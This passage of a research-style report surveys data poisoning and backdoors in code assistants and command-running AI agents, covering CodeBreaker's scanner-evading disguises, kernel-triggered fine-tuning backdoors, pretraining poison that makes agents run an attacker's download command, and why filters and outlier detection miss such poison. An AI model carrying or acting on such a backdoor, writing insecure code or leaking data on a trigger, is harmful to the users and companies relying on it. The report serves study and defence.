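where *d* measures how much the code's structure has changed, from 0 to 1, and *e* is the number of scanners that missed the flaw. A version that changes 5% of the structure and fools two scanners scores 1.90, while one that changes 12% and fools all three scores 2.64. The software kept the versions that fooled all three and sent the best of the others back to GPT-4 for another attempt. It usually needed three or four rounds. The group then tried the successful versions on two more scanners, CodeQL and SonarCloud, that had played no part in the selection. A second procedure disguised the code further to fool GPT-4 when it acted as the reviewer.

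#### Four attacks on the same model

Yan and colleagues compared CodeBreaker with the three earlier attacks. The main test used a flaw in web pages. Before a page displays what visitors type into a form, a safe function neutralises any program code in it. The unsafe alternative does not by default, so a visitor could enter a script as a username and have it run in other people's browsers.

The group fine-tuned CodeGen, a Salesforce code model with 350 million parameters, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. Of the poisoned files, 140 contained the insecure code along with the trigger, a short comment. The other 20 contained the safe version without the trigger. The group then gave the model 40 unfinished programs, asked for ten suggestions for each at three levels of randomness, and reported the highest rate.

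| Attack | Defence it was meant to defeat | Insecure suggestions after one pass through the data | After three passes | Highest rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 38.5% | 38.5% | 1.8% |
| Covert | Scanning the training files | 6.3% | 8.0% | 0% |
| TrojanPuzzle | Scanning and text search of the training files | 3.5% | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| CodeBreaker, scanner version | Scanning of training files and suggestions | 44.5% | 30.8% | 0.5% |
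| CodeBreaker, GPT-4 version | Review of both by GPT-4 | 46.3% | 35.3% | 0.3% |

Hiding the code in comments or leaving out a word made the attack much less effective, while CodeBreaker's disguise weakened it only slightly. The poisoned models did about as well as a clean one on general programming tests.

Yan and colleagues report the "actual" success of the three earlier attacks as zero, because scanners and GPT-4 detected all the insecure code they produced. Zero is a reasonable figure for a programmer who scans every suggestion with a tool that has a rule for this flaw. A programmer who accepts suggestions without scanning them gets the flaw from any of the four attacks, so Simple would work about as well as CodeBreaker. The figures may also differ from what the earlier attacks achieved in their inventors' own tests, because a competing group reconstructed the attacks for this comparison.

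#### How good the disguise was

For most of the 15 flaws that Yan and colleagues examined in detail, the rewritten code got past all five scanners nearly every time. But CodeQL caught 38% of the rewrites for one flaw and 18% for another. An attacker can test rewrites against any public scanner, so a company's private rules would probably catch more of them than public tools would.

Language models also caught some of the insecure code when they reviewed it. In a test of 30 flaws disguised to evade GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 recognised one and Google's Gemini Advanced five. GPT-4 also flagged as dangerous all 20 harmless programs that used one common but risky Python function. These models date from 2024, and newer ones analyse code much better, so the same disguises might not work today.

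An experienced programmer might also notice the disguise, because it can make a simple line of code suspiciously complicated. Hiding the web page flaw from scanners took only a small change, but hiding one outdated security function from GPT-4 required changing about 70% of the code's structure.

### Triggers that programmers type themselves

An attacker gains little from a backdoor if no programmer types the trigger. The trigger comment in the tests above was a full sentence that few people would write word for word. Yan and colleagues therefore also tried a line of code that programmers normally include when they build this kind of web page. After one pass, the scanner version of CodeBreaker gave insecure suggestions 39% of the time with the line and 8% without it. An ordinary trigger reaches more people, but here it also led to more insecure suggestions when the trigger was absent, which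 increases the chance that somebody notices.

In January 2024, Aghakhani and colleagues replaced the fixed trigger phrase in their attack with a situation, such as a programmer writing any function that displays a web page in response to a visitor's request. Yan and colleagues tested CodeBreaker with this kind of trigger and found that, for about 39% of the prompts, at least one of 50 suggestions was insecure. This result is much weaker than it sounds next to the percentages in the table, because for about six in ten prompts none of the 50 suggestions contained the flaw, and most people look at only the first few.

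Later studies have looked for triggers that pick out particular users. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger generalise the earlier attacks and examine how an attacker can exploit the context in which an assistant completes code. They point out that a model's creators may introduce the flaws unknowingly, through poisoned data. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) use a programmer's coding style as the trigger. They fine-tune models to write vulnerable code for prompts in a chosen style and behave normally otherwise. Because victims don't type anything unusual, searching prompts for a strange phrase won't reveal the trigger.

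#### A backdoor for the Linux kernel

In July 2026, the security company AISLE published an experiment in which the trigger was a whole codebase. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how Mada trained five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) to add a line whenever they repaired code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The line was harmless and only printed a message. The models came from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM and had between 8 and 117 billion parameters.

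Mada used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Most runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 (32%) showed kernel code repaired with the extra line. Another 787 showed the same bugs in similar software, including other operating systems, repaired without it, which taught the models to react only to Linux. The rest were mostly repairs in other programming languages. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model and cost about $30 in computing.

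All five models added the line to every kernel repair in the test and to none of the 328 repairs to other code. They also fixed the original bug every time, so a reviewer who only checked whether the bug was gone would have approved the change.

The 463 prompts used to test the models on unfamiliar kernel code came from only four files, so the test was narrower than the number of prompts suggests. Mada writes that the models recognised the kernel by its file paths and coding style, but he does not report a test that separates the two. A model that had learned only Linux's folder names would get the same perfect score. Testing the models on kernel code under another project's path would show whether they had learned to recognise the code itself.

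AISLE sells a security product that can run on open models, and Mada's post promotes it, so an independent replication would be useful. The basic result is still plausible, given how much of the training data contained the extra line.

### Ten examples for under $100

The same month, Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, reported planting a flaw with much less data. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, an article on the French programming site Developpez.com, warns that such backdoors could run code remotely or steal confidential data.

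According to Digital Trends, she began by fine-tuning an open-weight model to change its JavaScript coding conventions, even when the user told it not to. She then taught it to write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make it do this reliably, and the process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

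Semgrep makes one of the scanners that CodeBreaker was designed to fool. Its article from that month, *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), argues that nobody can reliably detect a backdoor in a downloaded model, but does not describe Paxton-Fear's test. Digital Trends does not name her model, give a success rate, or say how many clean examples she used, so the ten examples are hard to compare with the results of other experiments. They could have been all of her training data or a tiny part of it. It is also unclear whether the model needed a trigger to write insecure code. If it wrote such code for everyone, this was targeted poisoning in this report's terms, and a user would have had a better chance of discovering it.

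The number is low compared with the 50 to 90 examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed for the switch to German, and most of the OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues tested did not learn their insecure-code backdoor. The difference may come from the training settings, which an outsider who uploads ten files to GitHub cannot change. Someone who controls the fine-tuning can raise the learning rate or repeat the examples until the model learns them.

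### GitHub stars as a safeguard

An attacker must get files into the training data, and many model developers choose code repositories by their number of stars. For their own dataset, Yan and colleagues collected Python repositories with at least 100 stars and kept the 1,000 most popular for each quarter from 2017 to 2022, about 24,000 in all. The developers of OLMo 2 required only two stars.

Yan and colleagues assume that attackers will inflate a repository's popularity so that developers collect it. One person can do this by starring the repository from many accounts. On Hugging Face, 657 suspicious accounts liked the fake Privacy Filter within a day, which shows how easily this can work. If GitHub were as easy to manipulate, an attacker could meet a threshold of 600 stars with a similar number of accounts.

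Even genuine stars are weak evidence about any particular file. People star a repository, often without reading its code, and the stars stay when the owner adds new files. An attacker could therefore run a useful project for a year, earn genuine stars, and add the poisoned files shortly before a developer copies it. The 160 files in the CodeBreaker test would fit easily into one medium-sized project.

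A high star threshold also excludes a lot of good code by people who never promoted it. Star counts are a reasonable rough way to filter out abandoned exercises and empty projects, but a security check needs to look at what the code does and who has changed it recently.

### From a chosen dataset to public code

The fine-tuning demonstrations mostly support a warning about downloading altered models, though they are sometimes taken as evidence that anyone could corrupt a leading assistant by planting code on GitHub. Mada and Paxton-Fear each produced a compromised version of a model, which a victim would have to download. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, flyingpenguin's blog reply to the Semgrep article, makes this point with file hashes. The altered model has a different hash, so anyone who checks that they have the original release is safe from this particular attack. That check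 does not help people who deliberately choose an unofficial version because its uploader claims to have improved it. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) for Microsoft, covers both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model.

CodeBreaker is closer to the GitHub scenario. It assumes that a company fine-tunes an existing model on public code, as many smaller companies do. But Yan and colleagues added the poison to the dataset themselves, after removing duplicates from the files they had collected. The 140 insecure files were seven copies each of 20 originals. A company that removed duplicates after collecting the poison would have kept only 20 of the 140 for Simple, Covert or CodeBreaker. The group writes that these attacks do not need the copies in practice, but the rates in the table come from runs that included them.

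Clean code that uses the safe function is a bigger obstacle. The group drew its clean training files at random from a pool of 432,243, of which 536 used the safe function for displaying web pages. A sample of about 80,000 files would contain roughly 99 of these, so the attacker's 140 insecure files outnumbered the clean examples. A large developer's training set would contain far more safe examples.

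How much clean code protects a model depends on the trigger. If the trigger is an odd sentence, more clean code would probably help as little as it did in the 250-document experiment, but the attacker has to get programmers to type it. If the trigger is an everyday line of code, many programmers will type it, but thousands of clean files will also contain that line followed by safe code. In Mada's experiment, all the kernel repairs in the main training group contained the extra line. If an attacker tried to get the same result through GitHub, the poisoned code would have to compete with the millions of lines of clean code in the real Linux kernel and its many public copies.

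An attacker could look for a trigger between these extremes, such as the name of a little-known library that one company uses. Few clean files would mention it, but that company's programmers would type it every day. This seems the most worrying version of the attack on public code, but none of these experiments shows whether it would work on a large developer's assistant.

Commercial assistants also learn differently from the models tested. The main CodeBreaker tests used a model with 350 million parameters, fine-tuned for up to three passes, and the effect of the poison often weakened between the first pass and the third. A commercial assistant is much larger and may train on a file only once in pretraining. It then goes through post-training, which often includes many programming tasks. This might weaken a backdoor, as clean training did with the language switch in Pythia, or leave it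 intact if the trigger never comes up. Larger models may also learn a backdoor from fewer examples. Mada mentions a 2025 study that planted one in a code model with about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000, or 0.004%.

### Whether any assistant in use has a backdoor

No code assistant in public use is known to have acquired a backdoor from planted code. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model. The company was arguing for more concern about such models, so it had no obvious reason to play down a known case.

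Mada writes that the threat "has already happened in the wild" and cites PoisonGPT, an altered model that repeated a falsehood and was uploaded to a public platform by its makers. But he also calls it a demonstration, and its makers changed a model rather than planting code for someone else to collect as training data. The hacker who reached Amazon Q users planted a prompt in the product's own code and did not change the model.

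The lack of known cases is weaker evidence against poisoning in commercial assistants, because outsiders cannot inspect their training data or weights. A case would also be hard to recognise from the assistant's suggestions alone. Programmers have published insecure code for decades, and an assistant that suggests a weak encryption mode may have learned it from them. An investigator would need to find a specific circumstance in which the assistant makes the mistake much more often than usual, and then trace that pattern to files in the training data.

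## Poisoned pretraining data in AI agents that run commands

A programmer can read an assistant's insecure suggestion and reject it, but an AI agent runs the commands it writes, and depending on its settings it may do so without asking for approval. It can edit files, install software or send data over the internet. If a backdoor makes an agent write one harmful command, that command can do damage before anyone reads it.

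The damage a poisoned agent can do depends on what it can access. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a model with a malicious rule in its weights cannot send data anywhere if it runs on an isolated computer. An agent that holds the passwords to a company's cloud account could delete the company's files and backups. As of 5 August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public case of someone planting a dormant rule in widely used agents and later triggering it to cause large-scale destruction.

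The evidence comes from experiments. Outsiders can reach a model's pretraining data much more easily than its post-training data, so the main question is whether a backdoor from pretraining remains after a developer trains the model on clean data to act as an agent.

### Two earlier results

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws when a trigger was present, then gave them safety training, which did not remove the backdoors. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) notes that in one configuration the models inserted flaws slightly more often after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger's group thought this could be noise or a side effect of the models becoming more capable. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), the backdoors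 lasted best in larger models and in models trained to reason step by step.

Hubinger's group planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which someone who can only publish web pages cannot do. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested a more accessible method, poisoning the pretraining data. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned with imitation conversations between a user and a chatbot. They then turned the models into chatbots with fine-tuning and preference training on clean data.

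They tried four attacks, and three had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots:

- A trigger made the models produce gibberish, in up to 100% of answers. This also worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.
- Another trigger made them repeat the text they had been given, which could expose private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, it revealed more than a hand-written request for the same text did from clean models.
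- Without any trigger, the models became more likely to favour a chosen product or a false fact, such as California being larger than Texas.
- A trigger meant to make them answer dangerous requests did not make them any less safe.

The last result does not contradict *Sleeper Agents*. The models had never learned to answer dangerous requests coherently, so safety training had no working backdoor to remove.

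The researchers argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a real dataset through Wikipedia alone. They multiplied Carlini and colleagues' 6.5% by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of one training set to get 0.27%. That would require editing every article, so a poison rate of 0.1% is better understood as a convenient experimental setting than as something one person could easily achieve.

### Building an agent from poisoned text

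Both studies tested what a model writes, but in October 2026, Anthropic staff and research fellows tested whether pretraining poison could make an agent produce a harmful command, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models with the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web text. They inserted the poison at random positions in the finished collection, so it did not have to get past FineWeb's filters.

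The main poison rate was 0.1% of tokens, or 100 million tokens in roughly 500,000 short documents. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and immediately runs it. The model only has to learn this one fixed command, so the attacker can wait until the model is in use to decide what the script does, and can change it at any time.

The post-training data was clean. The group fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line tasks. They then used preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers chosen for safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. Each trained model was a simple agent that read a request and replied with a command.

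#### Rare strings and ordinary paths

The group compared two triggers. One was a rare string, a row of unusual punctuation marks that does not occur in normal text. An attacker would have to put it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a support ticket. In the tests, it appeared in a short note attached to an unrelated task. This resembles prompt injection, but the note contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions might miss it.

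The ordinary string was a file path containing the word "anthropic", as might exist on that company's computers. All the paths in the experiment were invented. The user's request supplies the trigger, so the attacker has nothing more to do once the model is trained. The trigger is also hard to block, because removing every such path from the agent's input would stop the agent from doing legitimate work.

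#### Showing the behaviour or stating the rule

The poisoned documents also came in two forms, those that demonstrated the behaviour and those that stated it as a rule. In the recipe example, a demonstration could be a chatbot conversation in which the user mentions "Odile's kitchen" and the chatbot replies with a recipe containing cinnamon. A rule could be a sentence in the middle of an ordinary article saying that recipes from Odile's kitchen always contain cinnamon.

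For the demonstrations, the group wrote conversations in which the trigger led to the harmful command. They used 32 public chat formats but left out the one their own agents would use, since an outside attacker would not know it. For the rules, they had a language model write prose in 50 styles, such as forum answers and notes on software changes, that presented the link between trigger and command as a technical detail.

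Training on stated rules worked far better than training on demonstrations. With the ordinary-string trigger, the finished 4B agent produced the command in 92.7% of tests after training on rules and 3.2% after demonstrations. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that a demonstration teaches a way of replying that clean conversations can overwrite, while a rule teaches something closer to a fact that the agent can apply in new formats. Whatever the explanation, this is bad for defenders, because prose is harder to filter out than conversations with obvious formatting.

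### What 92.7% means

A test counted as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same request. The table also gives the rate for single attempts. All figures are averages of three training runs with rule-stating poison at 0.1%, measured after all post-training.

| Trigger | Model size | At least one success in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
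| Ordinary path | 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary path | 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary path | 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The group chose 32 attempts because a popular agent would encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker doesn't care which user is affected, but the single-attempt rate is more relevant to one person making one request. With the rare string, that rate was below 2% even in the largest model.

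The two columns also show that a minority of requests accounted for most of the rare string's successes. If every request had carried the same 1.8% risk, 32 attempts would have produced at least one success about 44% of the time, but the actual figure was 10.5%.

The researchers searched the agents' replies for the command and did not count infected computers. A second language model classified 98.5% of the ordinary-path commands and 93.7% of the rare-string commands as ones that would have worked if run. A real agent might also need the user's approval to run a command, or might lack internet access.

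#### Was the path really the trigger?

The group ran good checks on whether the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without the poison never produced the command, with or without a trigger. Poisoned models never produced it in a standard set of 300 command-line tasks. When the group removed the rare string from its test requests, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. The ordinary path worked just as well when the model had not seen it in training.

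These checks don't fully cover the ordinary-string trigger. Its test requests were about setting up software, and one published example is a request to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to that. For the rare string, the group had deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers.

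The reported checks also omit the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. If the agent produced the command for those too, the backdoor would affect more people than intended, but a developer would be more likely to find it.

#### No sign in ordinary tests

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, their commands exactly matched the expected ones in 11.5% of tests, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

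Post-training did not remove the poison's effect. With the ordinary path, the attack's success rate on the 4B models averaged 30.2% right after pretraining and 92.0% after fine-tuning, then hardly changed. Before fine-tuning, the models had not learned to respond in the agent's chat format. Learning it seems to have let them use what they had learned from the poisoned data.

#### How strong is the trend with size?

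On average, larger models were more vulnerable to the rule-stating poison. Every model trained on the same text with the same poison, so the comparison isolates the effect of size better than experiments that give larger models more data. But results varied widely between runs. With the ordinary path, the 1.7B models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, and the highest 0.6B result, 30.6%, exceeded the lowest 1.7B result.

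One additional run does not fit the trend well. The group trained a 1.7B model on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 rule-stating documents, about a tenth of the usual number. With the rare string, it succeeded in 20.8% of tests, twice the average of the 4B models. Chance may explain the result, since this was a single run, and the smaller amount of clean text may also have raised the rate.

### Lower poison rates

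The study's abstract gives the 4B model's success rate as roughly 92% and then states that the attack still works at a poison rate of 0.0005%, but the two figures come from different triggers. To test low poison rates, the group used the rare string as the trigger and trained one 4B model at each rate.

| Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Documents | At least one success in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
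|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

At the lowest rate, the agent produced the command at least once for 14 of 1,000 requests, and in about 22 of 32,000 attempts overall. It never did so for the same requests without the trigger, so the poison probably had an effect. The slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is most likely noise. Such a backdoor would be of little use against one chosen victim, but an attacker who could expose thousands of agents to the trigger might succeed a few times.

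The ordinary-string trigger, which was very effective at 0.1%, did worse in the group's few low-rate runs. With 2,500 documents, neither of the two smaller models ever produced the command after post-training. The group did not test the 4B model with that number of documents.

Five other runs used only 250 documents, the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish in the study by Souly and colleagues, and none succeeded. But these documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as the 250 in that study.

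### When clean training removes a backdoor

Other recent studies planted backdoors later in training, and training on clean data removed more of them. Zhan and colleagues taught coding agents to send a file of passwords to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. At first the attack worked in all 100 tests. After fine-tuning on clean coding tasks, it worked in 8% of tests with a 3B model, 20% with a 7B model and 7% with a 30B model. Reinforcement learning then made almost no difference, leaving the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%.

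These rates are for single attempts, so even the weakest of these backdoors worked more often than the rare string did in the 4B agent. But the largest model solved 33.7% of the tasks on a coding benchmark before the group planted the backdoor and only 6.7% afterward. A developer who tested the model before using it would probably notice that something was wrong.

Clean fine-tuning can remove simpler backdoors almost completely. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), it reduced the success rate of a basic trigger to 0% in a 1.5B model and below 5% in a 1B model.

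#### Poison in two stages

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that clean preference training can appear to disable a backdoor. They fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on data that included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. In a small share of these, they added a trigger phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Altering 90 refusals (2%) made the models comply more than 90% of the time when the phrase appeared. Clean preference training then brought this rate close to zero.

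The backdoor came back if the preference data was poisoned too. The group tested two common methods, one of which was direct preference optimisation, where the model learns straight from pairs of better and worse answers. For a 1.7B model, altering 0.5% of the refusals and reversing 1% of the pairs gave a success rate of 100%. Altering up to 4% of the refusals without changing the pairs gave 0%. Reversing 1.5% of the pairs alone gave 92.8%, so the reversed pairs caused most of the effect.

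The other method uses the pairs to train a separate reward model, which then scores answers during reinforcement learning. With this method, there is stronger evidence that a hidden remnant of the earlier poisoning survived. Reversing 5% of the pairs had almost no effect by itself, but it worked in the larger models if the fine-tuning data had also been poisoned. When the group put a round of clean direct preference optimisation between the two poisoned stages, the old backdoor mostly stayed inactive.

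#### Why the results differ

Clean training probably removes a backdoor best when it covers the situation where the backdoor operates. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data taught the models how to respond to harmful requests, the behaviour the poison had changed. The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* had less to do with flaws in code.

This does not fully explain the Anthropic group's result, because nearly half of their clean fine-tuning data was command-line tasks. The form and amount of the poison may have mattered more. The later-stage studies taught their backdoors through examples of the behaviour, and examples were much weaker than stated rules in the Anthropic experiment. Nobody seems to have compared planting the same backdoor in pretraining and in fine-tuning, with the same clean training afterwards.

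### Reaching the later stages from outside

Developers usually control post-training data more closely than pretraining data, but outsiders can sometimes tamper with it. Many developers now train agents on recordings of a stronger "teacher" agent using websites. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) showed in *Malice in Agentland* that an attacker can poison these recordings by controlling a page the teacher visits. Hidden text on the page contains a trigger and an instruction, and the teacher follows the instruction. A new agent trained on the recording learns to act the same way when it sees the trigger.

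Prompt injection becomes data poisoning when the developer saves the result and trains on it. In one test, 200 of 4,000 recordings contained the harmful action. Across the methods tested, a small number of poisoned examples could make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time. Further reinforcement learning on clean tasks made the agents better at their work but did not remove the backdoor.

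Attackers can also poison the tasks used in reinforcement learning, even when a program checks the answers. This kind of training has no human preferences to falsify, and Sanderson and colleagues consider it essentially safe from poisoned preference data. But in *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by adding 200 tasks, about 2% of the data, without changing the program that awards the points.

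Each poisoned task combined a solvable problem with a harmful request, and a model could earn points only if it complied with the request. Over many attempts, training made the model more likely to comply when the trigger was present. The five models tested gave harmful answers to triggered requests 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% after the same training without the poison. Their scores in mathematics, science and programming hardly changed.

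The attack's trigger is a long set of instructions, which a filter could recognise more easily than a short phrase. The trigger also gets around safeguards to some extent without poisoning. On one benchmark, it raised an unpoisoned model's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 18%, while the poisoned model reached 59% with the same trigger.

### What remains untested at frontier scale

The Anthropic group expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4B model. The average trend supports this, but it is based on only three small model sizes, and results varied widely between runs. In the earlier pretraining study, only the attack that exposed private text clearly worked better on larger models.

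The amount of poison needed for a much larger dataset is just as uncertain. Olmo 3 trained on about 6 trillion tokens, 60 times as many as these agents. If the attack needs a fixed number of documents, reproducing the main result would still take about 500,000, as many articles as the Pravda network publishes in about seven weeks. If the attack needs 0.1% of the tokens, it would take 30 million documents of the same length, more than eight years of the network's output.

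Commercial training also has stages that the experiment left out or kept small. Many developers finish pretraining on carefully selected text, and nobody has measured how that affects this kind of backdoor. Their agents also go through far more reinforcement learning than the experiment's 200 one-step tasks, and often work through long sequences of commands. That extra training could weaken a backdoor or make the agent better at carrying out the harmful action.

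The payload was also a single fixed command, which a monitoring program could learn to recognise. An agent that adapted its attack to each computer, or hid a different flaw in every program it edited, would be much harder to catch. The group did not test whether poisoned pretraining data can teach an agent to do either.

Developers could answer some of these questions themselves. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* suggests that they add harmless backdoors to their large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones still work in the finished model. A trigger that made an agent print a meaningless word would be enough for this test and would not put any user's computer at risk.

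## Detecting poisoned data and limiting the damage

A developer can look for poison in the training data, in the finished model, or in what the model does when people use it. It makes sense to start with the data, because material removed before training cannot affect the weights. However, the usual cleaning tools detect repetitive or badly formatted text, so they can miss poison that is well formatted and not repetitive.

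### Knowing where the data came from

A provenance record contains an item's source, collection date and later history. It often includes a content hash so that later users can check whether the file has changed. The record cannot show whether the item's content is correct, but it helps a developer who learns that a site is malicious find everything else that came from that site.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched this way for tools that feed false or meaningless text to AI crawlers. They collected addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit and looked them up in Common Crawl's index. The archive held 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses, and the group confirmed that it contained output from a data-poisoning service. One page generated by Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of text, had also reached the released FineWeb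 dataset.

The researchers had to know the addresses first, so they could not have found a site whose owner kept it secret. They also relied on Common Crawl publishing its index and archived pages, and AI companies that run their own crawlers publish neither.

### What the usual filters let through

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how many planted web comments would survive data cleaning. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive for comment sections. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages, then ran the copies through filters used for Olmo 3's training data. The table applies the rates they measured to 100,000 pages.

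| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

About 0.13% of the pages would carry the poison into the training data, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Skipping pages without a comment section would leave about 6,300 comments to post. Choosing pages in English should reduce that number further, but moderation would raise it, because the 3.4% includes every page with a detected comment system, even those where a stranger's comment would be removed.

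The filters removed most of the pages, whether or not they were poisoned. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed the three filters, compared with 5.5% of the poisoned versions, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Deduplication did not affect how many pages survived, presumably because two different pages with the same comment are still different documents.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' test, rewriting removed the poison used in crude attacks, such as those meant to produce gibberish, but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

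Code filters did no better in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Three of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found a real defect, such as broken logic or a misused function, in two-thirds of the code files. The filters published with StarCoder2, a code model, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Someone would still have to upload the code to GitHub, since StarCoder2's data comes from repositories, but a tool already automates this.

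The group also ran text from crawler traps through the filters, and only 16.4% passed. When they added a full stop to the end of each paragraph, 91.9% passed.

A developer could use a language model to look for mistakes instead of relying on format. Zhang and colleagues tried six models on the same sample. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while agreement among the three people was 0.92.

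### Looking for outliers

Outlier detection assumes that poisoned items differ from the rest of the data. Software converts each item to numbers and flags items that are far from the others or form a suspicious cluster.

Detection works poorly when the attacker writes ordinary-looking examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three detectors on 5,040 clean mathematics examples and 100 poisoned ones. The researchers set the detectors to flag 2% of the data, which was close to the real poison rate, although a developer wouldn't normally know that rate. Most versions of the detectors found none of the poisoned examples, and the best version missed most of them.

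The results for images are better. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images that suppressed a range of attacks in 19 test configurations without requiring the share of poisoned data as an input. The filter looks for patterns shared by many images, since a handful of unrelated ones would have little effect on training. But it also flags images in datasets that contain no poison, and attackers who know how it works can make it less effective.

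In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built an attack with nothing suspicious for a filter to find. They told a "teacher" model to love the United Kingdom and to answer general questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the country or showed a detectable fondness for it. One remaining example converts 15°C to 59°F. Other models trained on the remaining answers still became much more likely to name the United Kingdom as a favourite.

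None of eleven defences reliably stopped the attack. One was a language model that was told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, and another rewrote every answer in different words. A classifier was trained on labelled samples to sort them into five groups, one clean and four with different targets. It was only about 30% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of the defences did stop older attacks, so they were not simply faulty.

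The attack is mainly a danger to developers who fine-tune on a complete dataset from someone they do not know. It is less suited to a stranger posting material on the open web, because the main datasets were entirely poisoned, and in smaller tests the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number.

### Why most alarms would be false

When poisoned documents are rare, even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a dataset contains 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter catches all 250 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. That adds about 100,000 clean documents, so only one in 401 flagged documents is poisoned. At a minute per document, one person would need about 42 weeks of 40 hours to review them all.

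| False-alarm rate | Clean documents flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 million | 0.005% |
| 1% | 1 million | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 20% |

These rates apply only if the filter catches all the poison, which no filter described here has done. Draganov and colleagues set one of their word-frequency filters to a 5% false-alarm rate, measured on a separate dataset. At that rate, filtering 100 million documents would produce five million false alarms.

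The developer could delete everything the filter flags instead of reviewing it. Losing 0.1% of a large web dataset would probably do little harm, unless the filter kept removing text in the same dialect or on the same subject. But deletion does not identify an attacker, and it protects the model only if the filter catches enough of the poison. If the filter catches 80% of the 250 poisoned documents, 50 remain, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. An attacker who expects this can plant 1,250 documents so that 250 remain.

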